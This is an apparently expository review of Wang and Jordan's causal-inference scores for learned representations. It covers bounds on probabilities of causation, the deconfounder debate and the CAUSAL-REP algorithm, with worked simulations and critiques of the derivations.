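The reply is correct about averages, but forcing a feature off differs from giving a drug in individual cases. A 60-year-old's response to a drug does not normally depend on the ages of other patients, and turning one pixel of a photograph black produces the same image whatever else is in the collection. But forcing the face off in a given photograph of a dog has a 95% chance of producing a scene without a dog in collection A and a 10% chance in collection B. The collection determines what the intervention does to a photograph, as well as which photographs receive it.

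The two kinds of dependence also need different corrections. For cases like the one with age, *Transporting observational study results to a target population of interest* describes weighting the patients in a study so that they resemble the target population, which works if the effect at each age carries over to that population. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* describes a case closer to the dog's face. Suppose a study finds a large benefit from cycling, but only because most of the rides were on hills. A programme with rides on flat ground would not reproduce the benefit, even if its riders were just like those in the study. The researchers would need to know which rides were hilly and estimate the effect of each kind of ride separately.

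For the dog's face, this would give a PN of 1 for erasing the dog and a PN of 0 for turning its head, in both collections A and B. But somebody would have to identify the different ways of turning the feature off, which is hard when a network has learned a feature with no everyday name.

Researchers disagree about whether the observed mix of ways is a sensible default. Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024), in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding*, call it the "natural" choice when nothing else is known, and accept that it changes with the population. In their example, two identical shops each sell two products, and the owners want to know how total sales affect revenue. Suppose the products cost $10 and $2 and their sales vary equally. An extra sale then brings in $6 on average for an owner who lets the mix of products follow its usual pattern, but $2 for an owner who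 changes total sales only by advertising the cheaper product.

Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, agree that any causal claim about an aggregate assumes some distribution over its components. But they object to selecting the observed cases that have the desired total, which they say "mistakes a sampling technique for an experimental intervention". One reason is that a confounder could then look like an effect of the aggregate. This objection is weaker against functional interventions, because they keep the distribution of C fixed and Wang and Jordan's graph has no arrow from C directly to the label. Their other reason, which applies fully, is that selecting from observed cases cannot show what would happen in cases that never occur in the data, and people often want causal estimates for exactly those cases. For example, if every dog in a collection stands on grass,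 resampling the images will never produce a dog on a beach.

A later paper co-written by Wang, *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026), narrows the ambiguity by letting the user specify what must stay fixed. In its example, which concerns how the wording of a course description affects enrollment, the user might fix the subject of the course, and the method would look for influential features only in what remains, such as the style. Turning on a feature such as formality makes formal descriptions more common but does not change the enrollment that any particular description would attract. A similar rule for photographs could require the dog to stay in the picture. Turning its head would then be allowed but erasing the dog would not, and the PN of "dog face" would be 0 in both collections. If the rule allowed only erasing the dog, PN would be 1 in both. Either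 rule makes the score independent of the mix of faceless photographs, but the score then depends on which rule the user chooses.

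## Can the scores be computed from ordinary data?

PN, PS and PNS all compare the labels an example would have with and without the feature, but a dataset contains only one of these labels for each example. Wang and Jordan therefore replace the pair of labels with two averages that experiments could measure, which gives a range for PNS instead of an exact value. They then estimate these averages from ordinary labeled data, which works only for some features.

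### From pairs of labels to averages

If we could see both labels of every example, each example would belong to one of four groups:

| Group | Label with Z = z | Label with Z ≠ z | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responders | y | not y | r |
| Reversed | not y | y | s |
| Always labeled | y | y | u |
| Never labeled | not y | not y | v |

PNS is the share of responders, r. If an experiment forces the feature to z, the examples with label y are the responders and the always-labeled, whose combined share is a. If it forces the feature away from z, the examples with label y are the reversed and the always-labeled, whose combined share is b.

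a = P(Y = y | do(Z = z)) = r + u

b = P(Y = y | do(Z ≠ z)) = s + u

Subtracting gives a − b = r − s, so PNS = a − b + s. Since s cannot be negative, PNS is at least a − b. It equals a − b exactly when no examples are reversed. This assumption, called monotonicity, means that turning the feature on never removes an example's label.

There is also an upper limit. Responders have the label when the feature is on, so they cannot outnumber the share a. They lack it when the feature is off, so they cannot outnumber the share 1 − b. Together:

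max(0, a − b) ≤ PNS ≤ min(a, 1 − b)

In a 2000 paper also titled *Probabilities of causation*, Jin Tian and Pearl proved that experiments alone cannot give a narrower range when the feature and label each have two values. Wang and Jordan extended the lower bound to features with any number of values. They use the lower bound because a high lower bound, unlike a high upper bound, guarantees a high PNS.

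In the simulation where noise flips a fifth of the labels, Y₁ = 1 in 80% of examples when Z₁ is forced on and in 20% when it is forced off. PNS must therefore lie between 0.6 and 0.8. Under the flipping rule it is 0.8, because the label follows the feature in 80% of examples and is reversed in the other 20%. PNS would be 0.6 if the label followed the feature in 60% of examples, was always present in 20% and was never present in 20%. It would be 0.64 if each example had two independent noise bits, one for each setting of the feature. All three mechanisms produce the same two averages, so a larger experiment would not narrow the range.

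Nothing in this simulation affects both Z₁ and the label, so dividing the range for PNS by 0.8 gives a range of 0.75 to 1 for both PN and PS. Wang and Jordan's plots for Z₁ show values close to 0.75, although the exact PN and PS are both 1. Without confounding, PN is at least 1 − b/a, which is 0.75 here because the label is four times as likely with the feature on. Tian and Pearl connect this lower bound to a rule that courts often use, which holds a defendant responsible if exposure more than doubles the risk of harm, because a doubled risk guarantees a PN of at least one half.

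### When monotonicity is plausible

If annotators use the label "dog" for any photograph that contains a dog, adding a dog's face should never remove that label. Adding the face could remove the label "exactly one dog" from a photograph that already shows a dog from behind. Random labeling errors can also break monotonicity, as the flipped labels do.

Tian and Pearl give a partial check. Under monotonicity, the share of all examples that actually have the label must lie between b and a, so a share outside this range refutes monotonicity, but a share inside it doesn't confirm it. In the simulation, 44% of examples have the label, which is between 20% and 80%, even though a fifth of the examples are reversed and so violate monotonicity.

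The lower bound remains valid without monotonicity, but it can rank features in the wrong order. Suppose one feature has 50% responders and 30% reversed examples, and another has 30% responders and no reversed examples. Their PNS values are 0.5 and 0.3, but their lower bounds are 0.2 and 0.3. Wang and Jordan's method chooses features by the lower bound, so it would choose the second feature, which has the lower PNS.

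### Narrowing the range

Observed frequencies can narrow the range when a common cause links the feature to the label. A reversed example always has either the feature or the label but not both, so s cannot exceed the share of examples on which the two disagree. Since PNS = a − b + s, this gives another upper limit. Write P(y) for the share of examples that have the label. The full range that Tian and Pearl derived is:

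max{0, a − b, P(y) − b, a − P(y)} ≤ PNS ≤ min{a, 1 − b, share that agree, a − b + share that disagree}

Adding ordinary data to the experimental averages can narrow the range for PNS. In the photographs of parks and streets, for example, the label is "dog" on 45% of photographs whether grass is forced on or off, so the experimental averages put PNS for grass between 0 and 0.45. On 22% of the actual photographs, either grass or the label "dog" is present without the other, which lowers the upper limit to 0.22.

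We can narrow the range by calculating it separately for each setting. In parks, 80% of photographs have the label whether or not we force grass on, so at most 20% can be responders. On streets, at most 10% can be responders. Half the photographs come from each setting, so the overall PNS is at most 0.15.

The exact PNS within this range depends on what happens to the rest of the picture. If forcing grass on or off leaves any dog where it was, PNS is 0. If we replace the whole picture with a random one from the same setting, the dog may disappear along with the grass, and PNS is 0.125. Wang and Jordan's definition specifies how common each new image is but not how to pair it with the original, and the bounds hold for every pairing.

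*Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'* (Kuroki and Cai, 2012) introduced this way of narrowing the range by calculating it within groups. In its study of 192 breast-cancer patients, the method lowered the upper limit on PNS from 0.237 to 0.168, according to *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (Deja, 2026). Deja also gives the example of a health authority deciding who gets a scarce vaccine first. With trial data alone, the PNS of vaccination is between 20% and 57% for older patients and between 10% and 55% for younger ones. Adding data on patients who made their own choice could narrow these ranges to 20–40% for older patients and 40–55% for younger ones, which would put younger patients first.

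Splitting the data into groups can also raise the lower limit on PNS. Suppose parks and streets are equally common, and a feature adds 40 percentage points to the chance of the label in parks and subtracts 40 on streets. The overall difference is 0, but PNS must be at least 0.4 in parks, so it is at least 0.2 overall.

It is difficult to get enough data for every group. Wang and Li (2025), in *Estimating Probabilities of Causation with Machine Learning Models*, simulated 50 million experimental and 50 million observational cases with 15 yes-or-no characteristics. Only about 2,000 of the 32,768 possible groups had at least 1,300 cases of each kind, the minimum they set. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilities of Causation with Mask-Augmented Data*, trained neural networks on the well-sampled groups to predict the limits for the others. In their simulations, the predictions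 were off by about 0.03 on average.

Other recent work uses causal knowledge to narrow the range. *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge* (Shu, Lei and Li, 2026) does this for causes with several values, using covariates and the variables through which a cause acts (mediators). *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how to use incomplete causal diagrams.

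### Features with more than two values

Wang and Jordan reduce a many-valued feature to two cases, z and everything else, so the bounds above are enough for their score. Other questions involve more than two values, such as whether the same photograph would be labelled "dog" with a dog's face, "cat" with a cat's face and "horse" with a horse's face. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gives explicit formulas for bounds on the probabilities of such combinations. Earlier formulas required repeated calculation and did not always give the narrowest possible bounds. In *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, Shu and Li (2026) proved that the new formulas do so for any number of values.

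Shu and Li's proof also reduces the number of unknowns in the calculation. For a feature and label with ten values each, the standard optimisation has 100 billion unknowns, while their version has 40 if the question concerns only two of the feature's values. They also point out that observed frequencies add no information to experimental results when the feature is independent of how the label would respond. The range for Z₁ in the simulation therefore stays at 0.6 to 0.8 whatever else we observe.

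*Probabilities of Causation for Continuous and Vector Variables* (Kawakami, Kuroki and Tian, 2024) covers causes that are continuous or consist of several numbers, as most representations do. It compares two values of the cause, x₀ and x₁, by the share of cases whose outcome would be below some threshold with x₀ but not with x₁. For a single cause and outcome, this share can be calculated exactly if there is no confounding and changing the cause never reverses the order of two cases' outcomes. For example, a patient who has higher blood sugar than another at one dose of insulin must not have lower blood sugar than that other patient when both take a different dose. This condition requires outcomes that can be ordered. "Dog", "cat" and "horse" have no natural order, so a user would have to treat each label as a separate yes-or-no outcome.

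### Why observed frequencies need adjusting

All these bounds use the results of interventions. One could edit photographs and ask annotators to label them, but Wang and Jordan want to use a collection that already exists. The obvious shortcut is to replace a − b with the difference between observed shares:

P(Y = y | Z = z) − P(Y = y | Z ≠ z)

This works for Z₁ in the simulation and gives 0.6, but it fails for Z₂, which copies Z₁ with a 10% error rate and has no effect on Y₁. Y₁ is 1 in 71% of examples with Z₂ on and in 24% of those with Z₂ off. The difference, 0.47, is supposed to be a lower bound on PNS, but the exact PNS is 0 because changing Z₂ while leaving Z₁ alone does not change Y₁.

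The difference arises because Z₁ is on in 86% of examples with Z₂ on, but in only 7% of those with Z₂ off. Holding Z₁ fixed removes the difference. Y₁ is 1 in 80% of examples with Z₁ on and 20% of those with Z₁ off, whatever the value of Z₂. Without this adjustment, the difference approaches 0.6 as Z₂ becomes a perfect copy of Z₁, which probably explains why Wang and Jordan's unconditional scores for Z₂ rise.

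Adjustment also requires examples in which the two features differ. They differ in about 100 of every 1,000 examples when the copy has 10% errors, and in about one when it has 0.1% errors. With a perfect copy they never differ, so we could not tell the effect of Z₂ from that of Z₁.

### Why the whole image cannot do the adjusting

The scores seem easy to compute under the assumed graph. Annotators see only the pixels, so P(Y | X) gives the label distribution for any image. We could change the pixels that make up a feature, hold the others fixed, and look up the new label distribution.

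Real images occupy only a thin part of the space of possible pixel values. Nearly all possible settings of 784 pixels look like static, not handwritten digits. Wang and Jordan call this problem rank degeneracy. They also find it in tweets about airlines, where most possible combinations of counts for "air", "airline" and "airlines" never occur in the data. They do not find it in a small dataset of chemical measurements of wine.

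Suppose two neighbouring pixels, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value, and annotators' brightness ratings match that value. The rules x₁, x₂ and 3x₁ − 2x₂ then fit every image equally well. But if we set x₁ to 1 and x₂ to 0, the rules predict ratings of 1, 0 and 3. More images in which the two pixels are equal would not tell us which rule is right.

In general, if a pixel xⱼ equals some function g of the other pixels on every image in the collection, then xⱼ − g(the other pixels) is zero on all of those images, so we can add any multiple of it to a prediction rule without changing the rule's fit. This difference can take any value on other images.

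Wang and Jordan therefore consider only features that use a limited set of inputs, S, and let the common cause C stand in for the rest of the image. In their illustration, all the pixels except the first equal the first plus a little independent noise. Setting C to the first pixel's value separates what the pixels share from the noise particular to each. That noise can vary freely, so we can learn how the label responds to it.

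They also mention converting each image into a shorter list of numbers without losing any information as a possible solution, but they do not use it because the conversion would have to suit each application. Recovering C is unnecessary if the inputs do not have this problem.

### Three conditions

*Desiderata for Representation Learning* gives three conditions under which an ordinary dataset determines the effect of forcing a feature. X_S stands for the inputs the feature uses.

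- **Pinpointability:** the input reveals C. Given X, only one value of C is possible, and a function h(X) calculates it, up to a change of coding.
- **Positivity:** C does not restrict X_S. Any range of values for X_S that occurs in the population also occurs for every value of C.
- **Observability:** the values of X_S fill their space. Any region of possible values with a positive size has a positive probability.

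If all three hold, we can calculate C for every example, and the effect of forcing the feature to z is:

P(Y | do(Z = z)) = ∫ P(C = c) · P(Y | Z = z, C = c) dc

Wang and Jordan start the derivation with the functional intervention, which draws new inputs that have the feature value z while holding C fixed. Positivity and observability ensure that the data contain the combinations of X_S and C that the intervention requires. Averaging the label over these inputs gives P(Y | Z = z, C). Pinpointability then lets us replace the unobserved C with h(X), and averaging over the whole population removes the link between C and the feature.

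For the photographs of parks and streets, h could read the setting from the trees and buildings, and the formula would then show that grass has no effect on the label.

### Recovering C without fixing the feature

Pinpointability requires the whole image to determine C, while positivity requires C to leave the pixels in S free to vary. These requirements conflict, but both can hold approximately if S is small. Suppose C has variance 1 and each pixel equals C plus independent noise with variance 1. One pixel leaves half of C's variance unexplained, three leave a quarter, and all 784 leave about 0.1%. The image therefore determines C almost exactly, yet any single pixel can still take any value given C.

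A feature that uses the whole image cannot vary freely when C is fixed. For example, the average of all 784 pixels is almost identical to C, so we cannot force the average up while holding C fixed. Wang and Jordan acknowledge that positivity fails when S contains every input. They suggest that it is more likely to hold for a few pixels that are far apart. Their algorithm uses penalties to favour features that satisfy positivity and observability.

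This is awkward for the feature "dog face". A face covers hundreds of pixels, and its eyes, nose and fur appear or disappear together. If pixels are independent once C is known, as the graph requires, C must include whether there is a face. But then we can't force the feature on while holding C fixed. Wang and Jordan accept that their method will miss features that cause strong correlations among pixels. They expect it to miss mainly backgrounds and textures, because pixels near the centre, where objects usually are, tend to be less correlated.

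In practice, users estimate C with a factor model, which explains the correlations among many observed variables by a few hidden ones. C must contain whatever links dogs to grass but not the dog's face. A coarse model may leave out both, and without the link, grass still seems to cause the label. A more detailed model may capture the link but include the dog's face too.

Wang and Jordan check pinpointability in a simulated example with 1,000 images of five highly correlated pixels. They fit a model with one hidden variable and measure how precisely the pixels determine it. The remaining variance is below 0.01 for every image, which they accept as close enough, though they call the threshold subjective. The check shows that the pixels determine the model's version of C, but not that this version contains the right things.

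If two features always occur together, the method can score neither. Suppose every dog stands on grass and no other photograph shows grass. C has to account for the two always occurring together, so it determines both, and positivity fails for each. Wang and Jordan argue that nobody could separate such features using these data alone.

### A bound for a whole dataset

Combining the lower bound with the adjustment gives Wang and Jordan's Theorem 5. For a dataset of n examples, it reads:

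PNSₙ(Z, Y) ≥ ∏ᵢ ∫ [P(Y = yᵢ | Z = zᵢ, C) − P(Y = yᵢ | Z ≠ zᵢ, C)] · P(C) dC

The conditional version also holds the other dimensions at their values in example i. In the simulation, each example whose label matches Z₁ contributes a factor of 0.6 to the conditional bound for Z₁, and every example contributes 0 to the bound for Z₂.

The inequality is guaranteed only if no factor in the product is negative, a condition the theorem does not state. If noise has flipped an example's label, that example contributes 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. This is a valid lower bound on the example's PNS of 0.2, but multiplying two negative bounds gives a positive number that may be too high. With ten examples, four of them flipped, the formula gives 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006, whereas the exact score is 0.8⁶ · 0.2⁴, or about 0.0004. Replacing negative factors with 0 would restore the guarantee, but a single flipped label would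 then reduce the bound for the whole dataset to 0.

The formula also averages the differences over C first, so a feature that raises the chance of the label in parks and lowers it equally on streets gets a bound of 0. Setting negative differences to 0 within each value of C, as in the calculation by groups, would give a higher bound that is still valid.

### The dispute over the deconfounder

The idea of recovering a common cause from many correlated variables comes from earlier work by Yixin Wang and David Blei. *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2018) proposed the deconfounder, a method for studying many causes at once, such as the effects of many genes on cell growth, when an unobserved confounder may affect both the causes and the outcome. The user fits a factor model to the causes, treats the model's hidden variable as a substitute for the confounder, and adjusts for it. This is meant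 to work because a confounder that affects several causes makes them correlated, so the correlations should reveal it.

*On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (D'Amour, 2019) gives examples in which this fails. In one, all the relations are linear, and the data fit the true effects no better than effects of the opposite sign or effects almost twice as large. Adding more causes does not necessarily narrow this range. D'Amour also proved that, unless there is no confounding, the data do not determine the causes' effects without assumptions about the form of the relation between causes, confounder and outcome, even if only one factor model fits the causes.

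Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020), in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, objected to the reasoning itself. Suppose we toss two fair coins and record a third variable that is 1 if they differ. The coins are independent of each other, and each coin alone is independent of the third variable, but together they determine it. Similarly, a hidden variable may make the causes independent of one another but not of what the outcome would have been, and the deconfounder needs both kinds of independence.

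Wang and Blei (2020), in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder*, replied that these counterexamples break the method's assumptions, which they restated more precisely. In particular, the causes must fully determine the substitute confounder. Ogburn and colleagues then agreed that the restated assumptions were enough to control confounding. But they objected that if the causes determine the substitute, it makes no sense to ask for the average outcome with the causes at one setting and the substitute at a value that belongs to another, just as it makes no sense to ask for the average outcome when A = 1 and A² = 10. Wang and Blei acknowledged that positivity fails for the full set of causes and said that their theorems relied on further technical assumptions.

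The objections about hidden confounding do not apply to Wang and Jordan's use of C, because their graph has no unobserved common cause of the pixels and the label. D'Amour makes an exception for this case. Wang and Jordan need C only to specify how to redraw the image and to deal with the fact that images cover pixel space sparsely.

For features that copy some of the pixels, the choice of factor model does not matter, as long as the model's hidden variable is a function of the image that makes the pixels exactly independent and the other conditions hold. Averaging over this variable is then the same as averaging over the remaining pixels. For other features the choice can matter, because there may be several ways to turn a feature on, and their proportions depend on C.

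The objection about positivity applies fully here. D'Amour proved that if the causes reveal the confounder, they must take different values for different values of the confounder, so some combinations of causes and confounder never occur. *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2019) raises the same problem. The problem exists whether or not there is confounding, and it is why Wang and Jordan restrict features to a subset of inputs. This restriction is severe for neural networks, whose features normally use the whole image.

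*Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models* (2020) shows that errors in estimating the hidden variable can bias the deconfounder even with unlimited data. Such errors can also cause bias when X and Y are not confounded. Suppose we adjust the score of Z₂ using an estimate of Z₁ that is wrong in a random 5% of examples. The lower bound on the PNS of Z₂ should be 0, but we get 0.18, or 0.05 if the estimate is wrong in 1% of examples. A spurious feature can therefore get a positive score even when the image almost reveals C.

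D'Amour recommends reporting the range of effects that fit the data under weaker assumptions, instead of a single estimate. For Z₂, the bound would range from 0 to 0.18 if up to 5% of the estimates of Z₁ might be wrong.

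## How does CAUSAL-REP learn a representation with a high score?

Wang and Jordan present one algorithm that computes the bound in Theorem 5 for a given representation and another, CAUSAL-REP, that searches for a representation with a high bound.

### Scoring a given representation

Algorithm 1 starts with a labeled dataset and a representation function f.

1. Fit a factor model to the inputs, ignoring the labels. In the simplest version, probabilistic principal component analysis, C consists of K hidden numbers, and each pixel is a weighted sum of these numbers plus independent noise.
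2. Check pinpointability. For each example, the fitted model gives a distribution of plausible values of C. Stop if these distributions are not narrow.
3. Check positivity and observability, and stop if either fails.
4. Estimate C for each example as the mean of its plausible values.
5. Fit a second model that predicts the label from f(X) and C together. This gives an estimate of P(Y | f(X), C).
6. Put the estimated probabilities into the formula for the bound.

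A larger K lets the model fit the inputs better, but the inputs are then less likely to determine all K numbers. Wang and Jordan therefore look for a K that passes the pinpointability check and produces simulated inputs resembling the real ones.

They illustrate the steps with their simulated images of five highly correlated pixels. The label is a brightness rating equal to 0.5·X₁ + X₂ plus noise, so it depends on only two pixels. The representation's two dimensions are X₂ and 0.5·X₁ + X₄, so the second mixes a relevant pixel with an irrelevant one. If each pixel equals C plus independent noise of the same size, the model in step 5 gives X₂ a coefficient of 1 and the mixed dimension only 0.2. The irrelevant pixel dilutes the relevant one, which lowers the dimension's score.

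### Searching for a better one

CAUSAL-REP is Algorithm 2. It uses the same factor model but treats f as unknown.

1. Fit the factor model to the training inputs and check pinpointability.
2. Estimate C for each training example.
3. Search for the f that maximises an objective made up of the bound and two penalties.
4. Set C aside and train a predictor that uses f(X) alone.
5. Apply this predictor to new data.

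The objective in step 3 is:

∑ⱼ log PNSₙ(Zⱼ, Y | Z₋ⱼ) + λ · R(f)

Here PNSₙ stands for its lower bound, R(f) contains the penalties, and λ sets their strength. The sum runs over the dimensions of the representation, so each dimension must contribute something the others do not.

The search also needs a family of candidate functions, and Wang and Jordan suggest three. The most flexible is neural networks with two hidden layers of 512 units, whose outputs have mean 0 and variance 1. Another is weighted averages of inputs such as word counts. In the most restrictive family, each dimension of the representation copies a single input or none.

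Changing f changes the relation between the features and the label, so the program has to re-estimate P(Y | f(X), C) throughout the search. With a linear model, a standard formula gives the new estimate directly. Otherwise, the program alternates between one small improvement to f and several updates to the model of the label.

The final predictor leaves out C because CAUSAL-REP puts no constraint on how C relates to the label. If C records whether a photograph was taken in a park, a predictor that used C could label an empty park "dog", which is the kind of mistake the method is meant to avoid.

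### Penalties for positivity and observability

The bound can be computed from data only for some features, as the conditions in the previous section require. Algorithm 2 has no separate check for positivity or observability, and instead uses penalties to steer the search towards features that satisfy them:

R(f) = (1/d) · ∑ⱼ log(1 − R²ⱼ) − α · ‖W‖²

Here d is the number of dimensions, and R²ⱼ is the share of the variation in feature j that a regression on C explains. The logarithm is 0 if C explains none of the variation, about −0.7 if it explains half, and about −4.6 if it explains 99%. If C explains all of it, the logarithm is minus infinity, and positivity fails because the feature cannot vary once C is fixed.

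But a low R² does not guarantee positivity. Suppose C is a single number distributed symmetrically around 0, and the feature is C². A straight-line regression then gives an R² of 0, even though C determines the feature.

The other penalty is meant to encourage observability. ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights in f, and α sets its importance relative to the R² penalty. Wang and Jordan argue that a large α leads to features that effectively depend on only a few inputs, and that such features are more likely to take all possible combinations of values.

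But squaring the weights makes the penalty smaller for many small weights than for a few large ones. In a weighted average of two words, weights of 1 and 0 have a sum of squares of 1, while two weights of ½ have a sum of ½. With 5,000 words, the penalty is smallest when every word has the same weight, which is the opposite of depending on a few inputs. Statisticians who want few inputs usually penalise the absolute size of the weights, which can push some of them to exactly 0. That would not help with weighted averages, because their weights always add up to 1. The family that copies single inputs needs no such penalty, since each dimension uses at most one input.

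### The linear case

The bound takes a simple form when the label is a number and depends linearly on the features and C:

Y = β₀ + β₁f₁(X) + … + β_d f_d(X) + γC + noise

The noise is normally distributed with variance σ². Suppose we standardise each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1. For example i, let Δᵢ = βⱼfⱼ(xᵢ) be feature j's contribution to the predicted label, and let eᵢ be the residual, the actual label minus the prediction. Wang and Jordan's derivation then amounts to five steps.

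1. Replace probabilities with densities. A continuous label takes any exact value with probability 0, so the calculation uses the height of the normal curve at the observed label.
2. Replace "feature off" with the feature's average, which is 0 after standardising. If we leave variation in C aside for now, the bound for one example is proportional to exp(−eᵢ²/2σ²) − exp(−(eᵢ + Δᵢ)²/2σ²).
3. Simplify both terms using the Taylor approximation exp(x) ≈ 1 + x, which is accurate when x is close to 0. The difference becomes qᵢ = (Δᵢ² + 2Δᵢeᵢ)/2σ².
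4. Use the same approximation in reverse to replace qᵢ with exp(qᵢ − 1). The product over all examples then becomes the exponential of a sum, and its logarithm is the sum of the terms qᵢ − 1.
5. Drop the terms that cancel. The products Δᵢeᵢ add up to roughly 0 because regression residuals are uncorrelated with the features. Averaging over C adds products of Δᵢ and C, and these also nearly cancel if the feature has little correlation with C, as the R² penalty encourages.

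Only the squares Δᵢ² remain, and they add up to nβⱼ². The result is:

log PNSₙ(Zⱼ, Y | Z₋ⱼ) ≈ nβⱼ²/2σ² + constant

The constant also contains σ², so it stays the same during the search only if σ² does.

The two uses of the Taylor approximation conflict. Step 3 is accurate when both exponents are close to 0, which makes qᵢ close to 0 as well, but step 4 is accurate only when qᵢ is close to 1. For example, if there is no residual and the feature contributes 0.2σ to the label, the difference in step 2 is 0.0198, and step 3 gives 0.0200. Step 4 then turns this into 0.375, about 19 times the difference in step 2. The approximation is therefore no longer a lower bound, and a high value does not guarantee a high PNS, though it may still be useful for ranking features.

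### What is left of the counterfactual idea

In the linear case, CAUSAL-REP looks for features with large regression coefficients after adjusting for C and the other features. It does not compute what would happen to an individual example's label. The "off" state is the feature's average, so for a feature such as "dog face" it would mean a partly present face.

The remaining causal content is the adjustment for C and the assumed graph, which justifies reading an adjusted coefficient as an effect. The adjustment can change the coefficients substantially. Suppose the label equals X₁, every pixel equals C plus independent noise, and C has ten times the variance of that noise. If the representation contains only X₄, its coefficient is 0.91 in a regression without C, because X₄ and X₁ are correlated through C, and 0 when the regression includes C.

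When the features are also uncorrelated with one another, the sum of the squared coefficients is how much variation in the label the representation explains beyond what C explains. Maximising the score is then ordinary training for accuracy, restricted to the variation in the inputs that C does not explain.

The linear score can be seriously misleading when features are correlated. Let g and h be two standardised quantities that are unrelated to each other and to C, and suppose the label is g plus noise. A representation with features g and h has coefficients of 1 and 0, so their squares add up to 1. If we replace these features with 0.995h + 0.1g and 0.995h − 0.1g, the new pair contains the same information, but its two features have a correlation of 0.98. We recover g by multiplying their difference by 5, so the coefficients are 5 and −5 and their squares add up to 50. Making the two features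 even more alike raises the sum without limit, and the penalties don't necessarily prevent this.

The problem is step 2, which moves one feature to its overall average while holding its near-copy fixed, a combination that rarely occurs in the data. If we instead moved the feature to its average among examples with the same value of the other feature, the sum would fall to about 2. That is still more than 1 because each mixed feature is almost useless without the other. The objective therefore favours dimensions that need one another, whether or not each captures something recognisable.

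### Flipped labels

Taking logarithms makes the problem of negative bounds worse. In the simulation, an example with a flipped label has a bound of −0.6, and a negative number has no logarithm. The objective in Wang's slides is a sum of logarithms over examples, so a single such example would leave it undefined once the bound replaces PNS. Raising negative bounds to 0 would not help, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. A small positive number would work, but the objective would then depend heavily on the number chosen.

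The linear approximation avoids the problem. Wang and Jordan do not discuss this, so the calculation below is not from their paper. It applies their formulas to the simulated feature Z₁ and label Y₁, treating the label as a number. The regression predicts 0.8 when the feature is on and 0.2 when it is off, with a residual variance of 0.16.

| Feature | Label | Share of examples | Bound | qᵢ (step 3) | exp(qᵢ − 1) (step 4) |
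|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0.32 | 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| On | Off (flipped) | 0.08 | −0.6 | −1.40 | 0.09 |
| Off | Off | 0.48 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Off | On (flipped) | 0.12 | −0.6 | −1.02 | 0.13 |

After step 3, the flipped examples still have negative values. The exponential in step 4 makes every value positive, so a flipped label subtracts a finite amount from the log score instead of making it undefined. The approximation that was 19 times too high for a weak feature therefore also makes the objective usable on noisy data.

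The average of qᵢ over all examples is 0.27, which equals β²/2σ² for this feature. It would be 0.85 if noise flipped 10% of the labels and 0.02 if it flipped 40%, so the score falls gradually as noise increases. The copied feature Z₂ has a coefficient of 0 once we adjust for Z₁, so it adds nothing to the score. With the exact bound, the logarithm for Z₂ would be minus infinity, so this one useless dimension would rule out the whole representation.

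Averaging also changes the result when either of two features is enough for the label. If the features are independent and each is on half the time, both have a conditional dataset score of 0 under the exact definition. The linear regression gives each a positive coefficient, with β²/2σ² equal to 0.5, because turning on one feature changes the label in examples where the other is off. CAUSAL-REP with a linear model can therefore keep both a dog's face and its tail, which would be rejected under the exact score.

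These results hold only for the linear model. For categorical labels, Wang and Jordan suggest a model that gives each category a probability, but they do not derive the corresponding score. If one computed the bound directly from those probabilities, flipped labels could again make it negative.

### Features that disappear into the common cause

CAUSAL-REP cannot find a feature that the factor model has already absorbed into C. In Wang and Jordan's illustration, every pixel except the first is a noisy copy of the first:

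Xⱼ = X₁ + εⱼ

Here C captures X₁, and the search can use only the small deviations εⱼ. If the label depends on X₁ alone, X₁ has an R² of 1 and an infinite penalty, while the deviations are unrelated to the label. The algorithm therefore finds no useful feature, even though one pixel determines the label.

If the label depends on X₂, the result depends on λ. Suppose X₁ has variance 1, the deviations have variance 0.01, and the label is X₂ plus noise with variance 1. X₂ explains half the variation in the label, but C explains 99% of the variation in X₂. The difference X₂ − X₁ is unrelated to C and so has no R² penalty, but it explains only 0.5% of the variation in the label. With 1,000 examples and no weight penalty, X₂ is better under the linear objective if λ is below about 108, and X₂ − X₁ is better if λ is higher. With 10,000 examples the threshold is ten times as high, because the score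 adds up over examples and the penalty does not. Keeping λ the same while collecting more data therefore weakens the penalty relative to the score.

Wang and Jordan acknowledge that the learned representation can be sensitive to the choice of factor model and the strength of the penalties. They find this sensitivity most often when the useful features are highly correlated with C, as with features tied to background texture.

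Absorption can also remove spurious features. The colour of a digit affects many pixels at once, so a factor model is likely to include it in C, and the R² penalty then makes the search less likely to use it. But the factor model is fitted without the labels, so it absorbs whatever makes pixels vary together, whether or not that causes the label. If a dog's face accounted for more of the shared variation than the grass did, the penalty could be larger for the face.

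### Two features that always occur together

If every dog stands on grass and no other photograph shows grass, C determines both the face and the grass. Each feature then has an R² of 1 and an infinite penalty, so CAUSAL-REP should in theory capture neither.

An ordinary network trained on the same photographs would use the face, the grass or both, and would predict well as long as the two kept occurring together. CAUSAL-REP gives up this accuracy because the data do not show which of the two features matters. In practice, a factor model only approximates C, so the R² of both features may be somewhat below 1. The penalty is then finite, so the algorithm may still choose either feature or a mixture of them.

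### Learning without labels

Wang and Jordan also adapt CAUSAL-REP to collections without labels. They start with one image of each subject and make several altered copies, for example by shifting the image slightly. They label each copy with the identity of its subject. With n subjects, this gives n yes-or-no labels ("is this subject 1?", "is this subject 2?" and so on). The algorithm then fits a factor model to all the copies and maximises the same objective, summed over the n labels.

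Contrastive learning, a common way to train networks without labels, also aims to tell subjects apart. It gives copies of the same image similar representations and copies of different images dissimilar ones. According to Wang and Jordan, the two methods coincide only when the parts of the input have no common cause.

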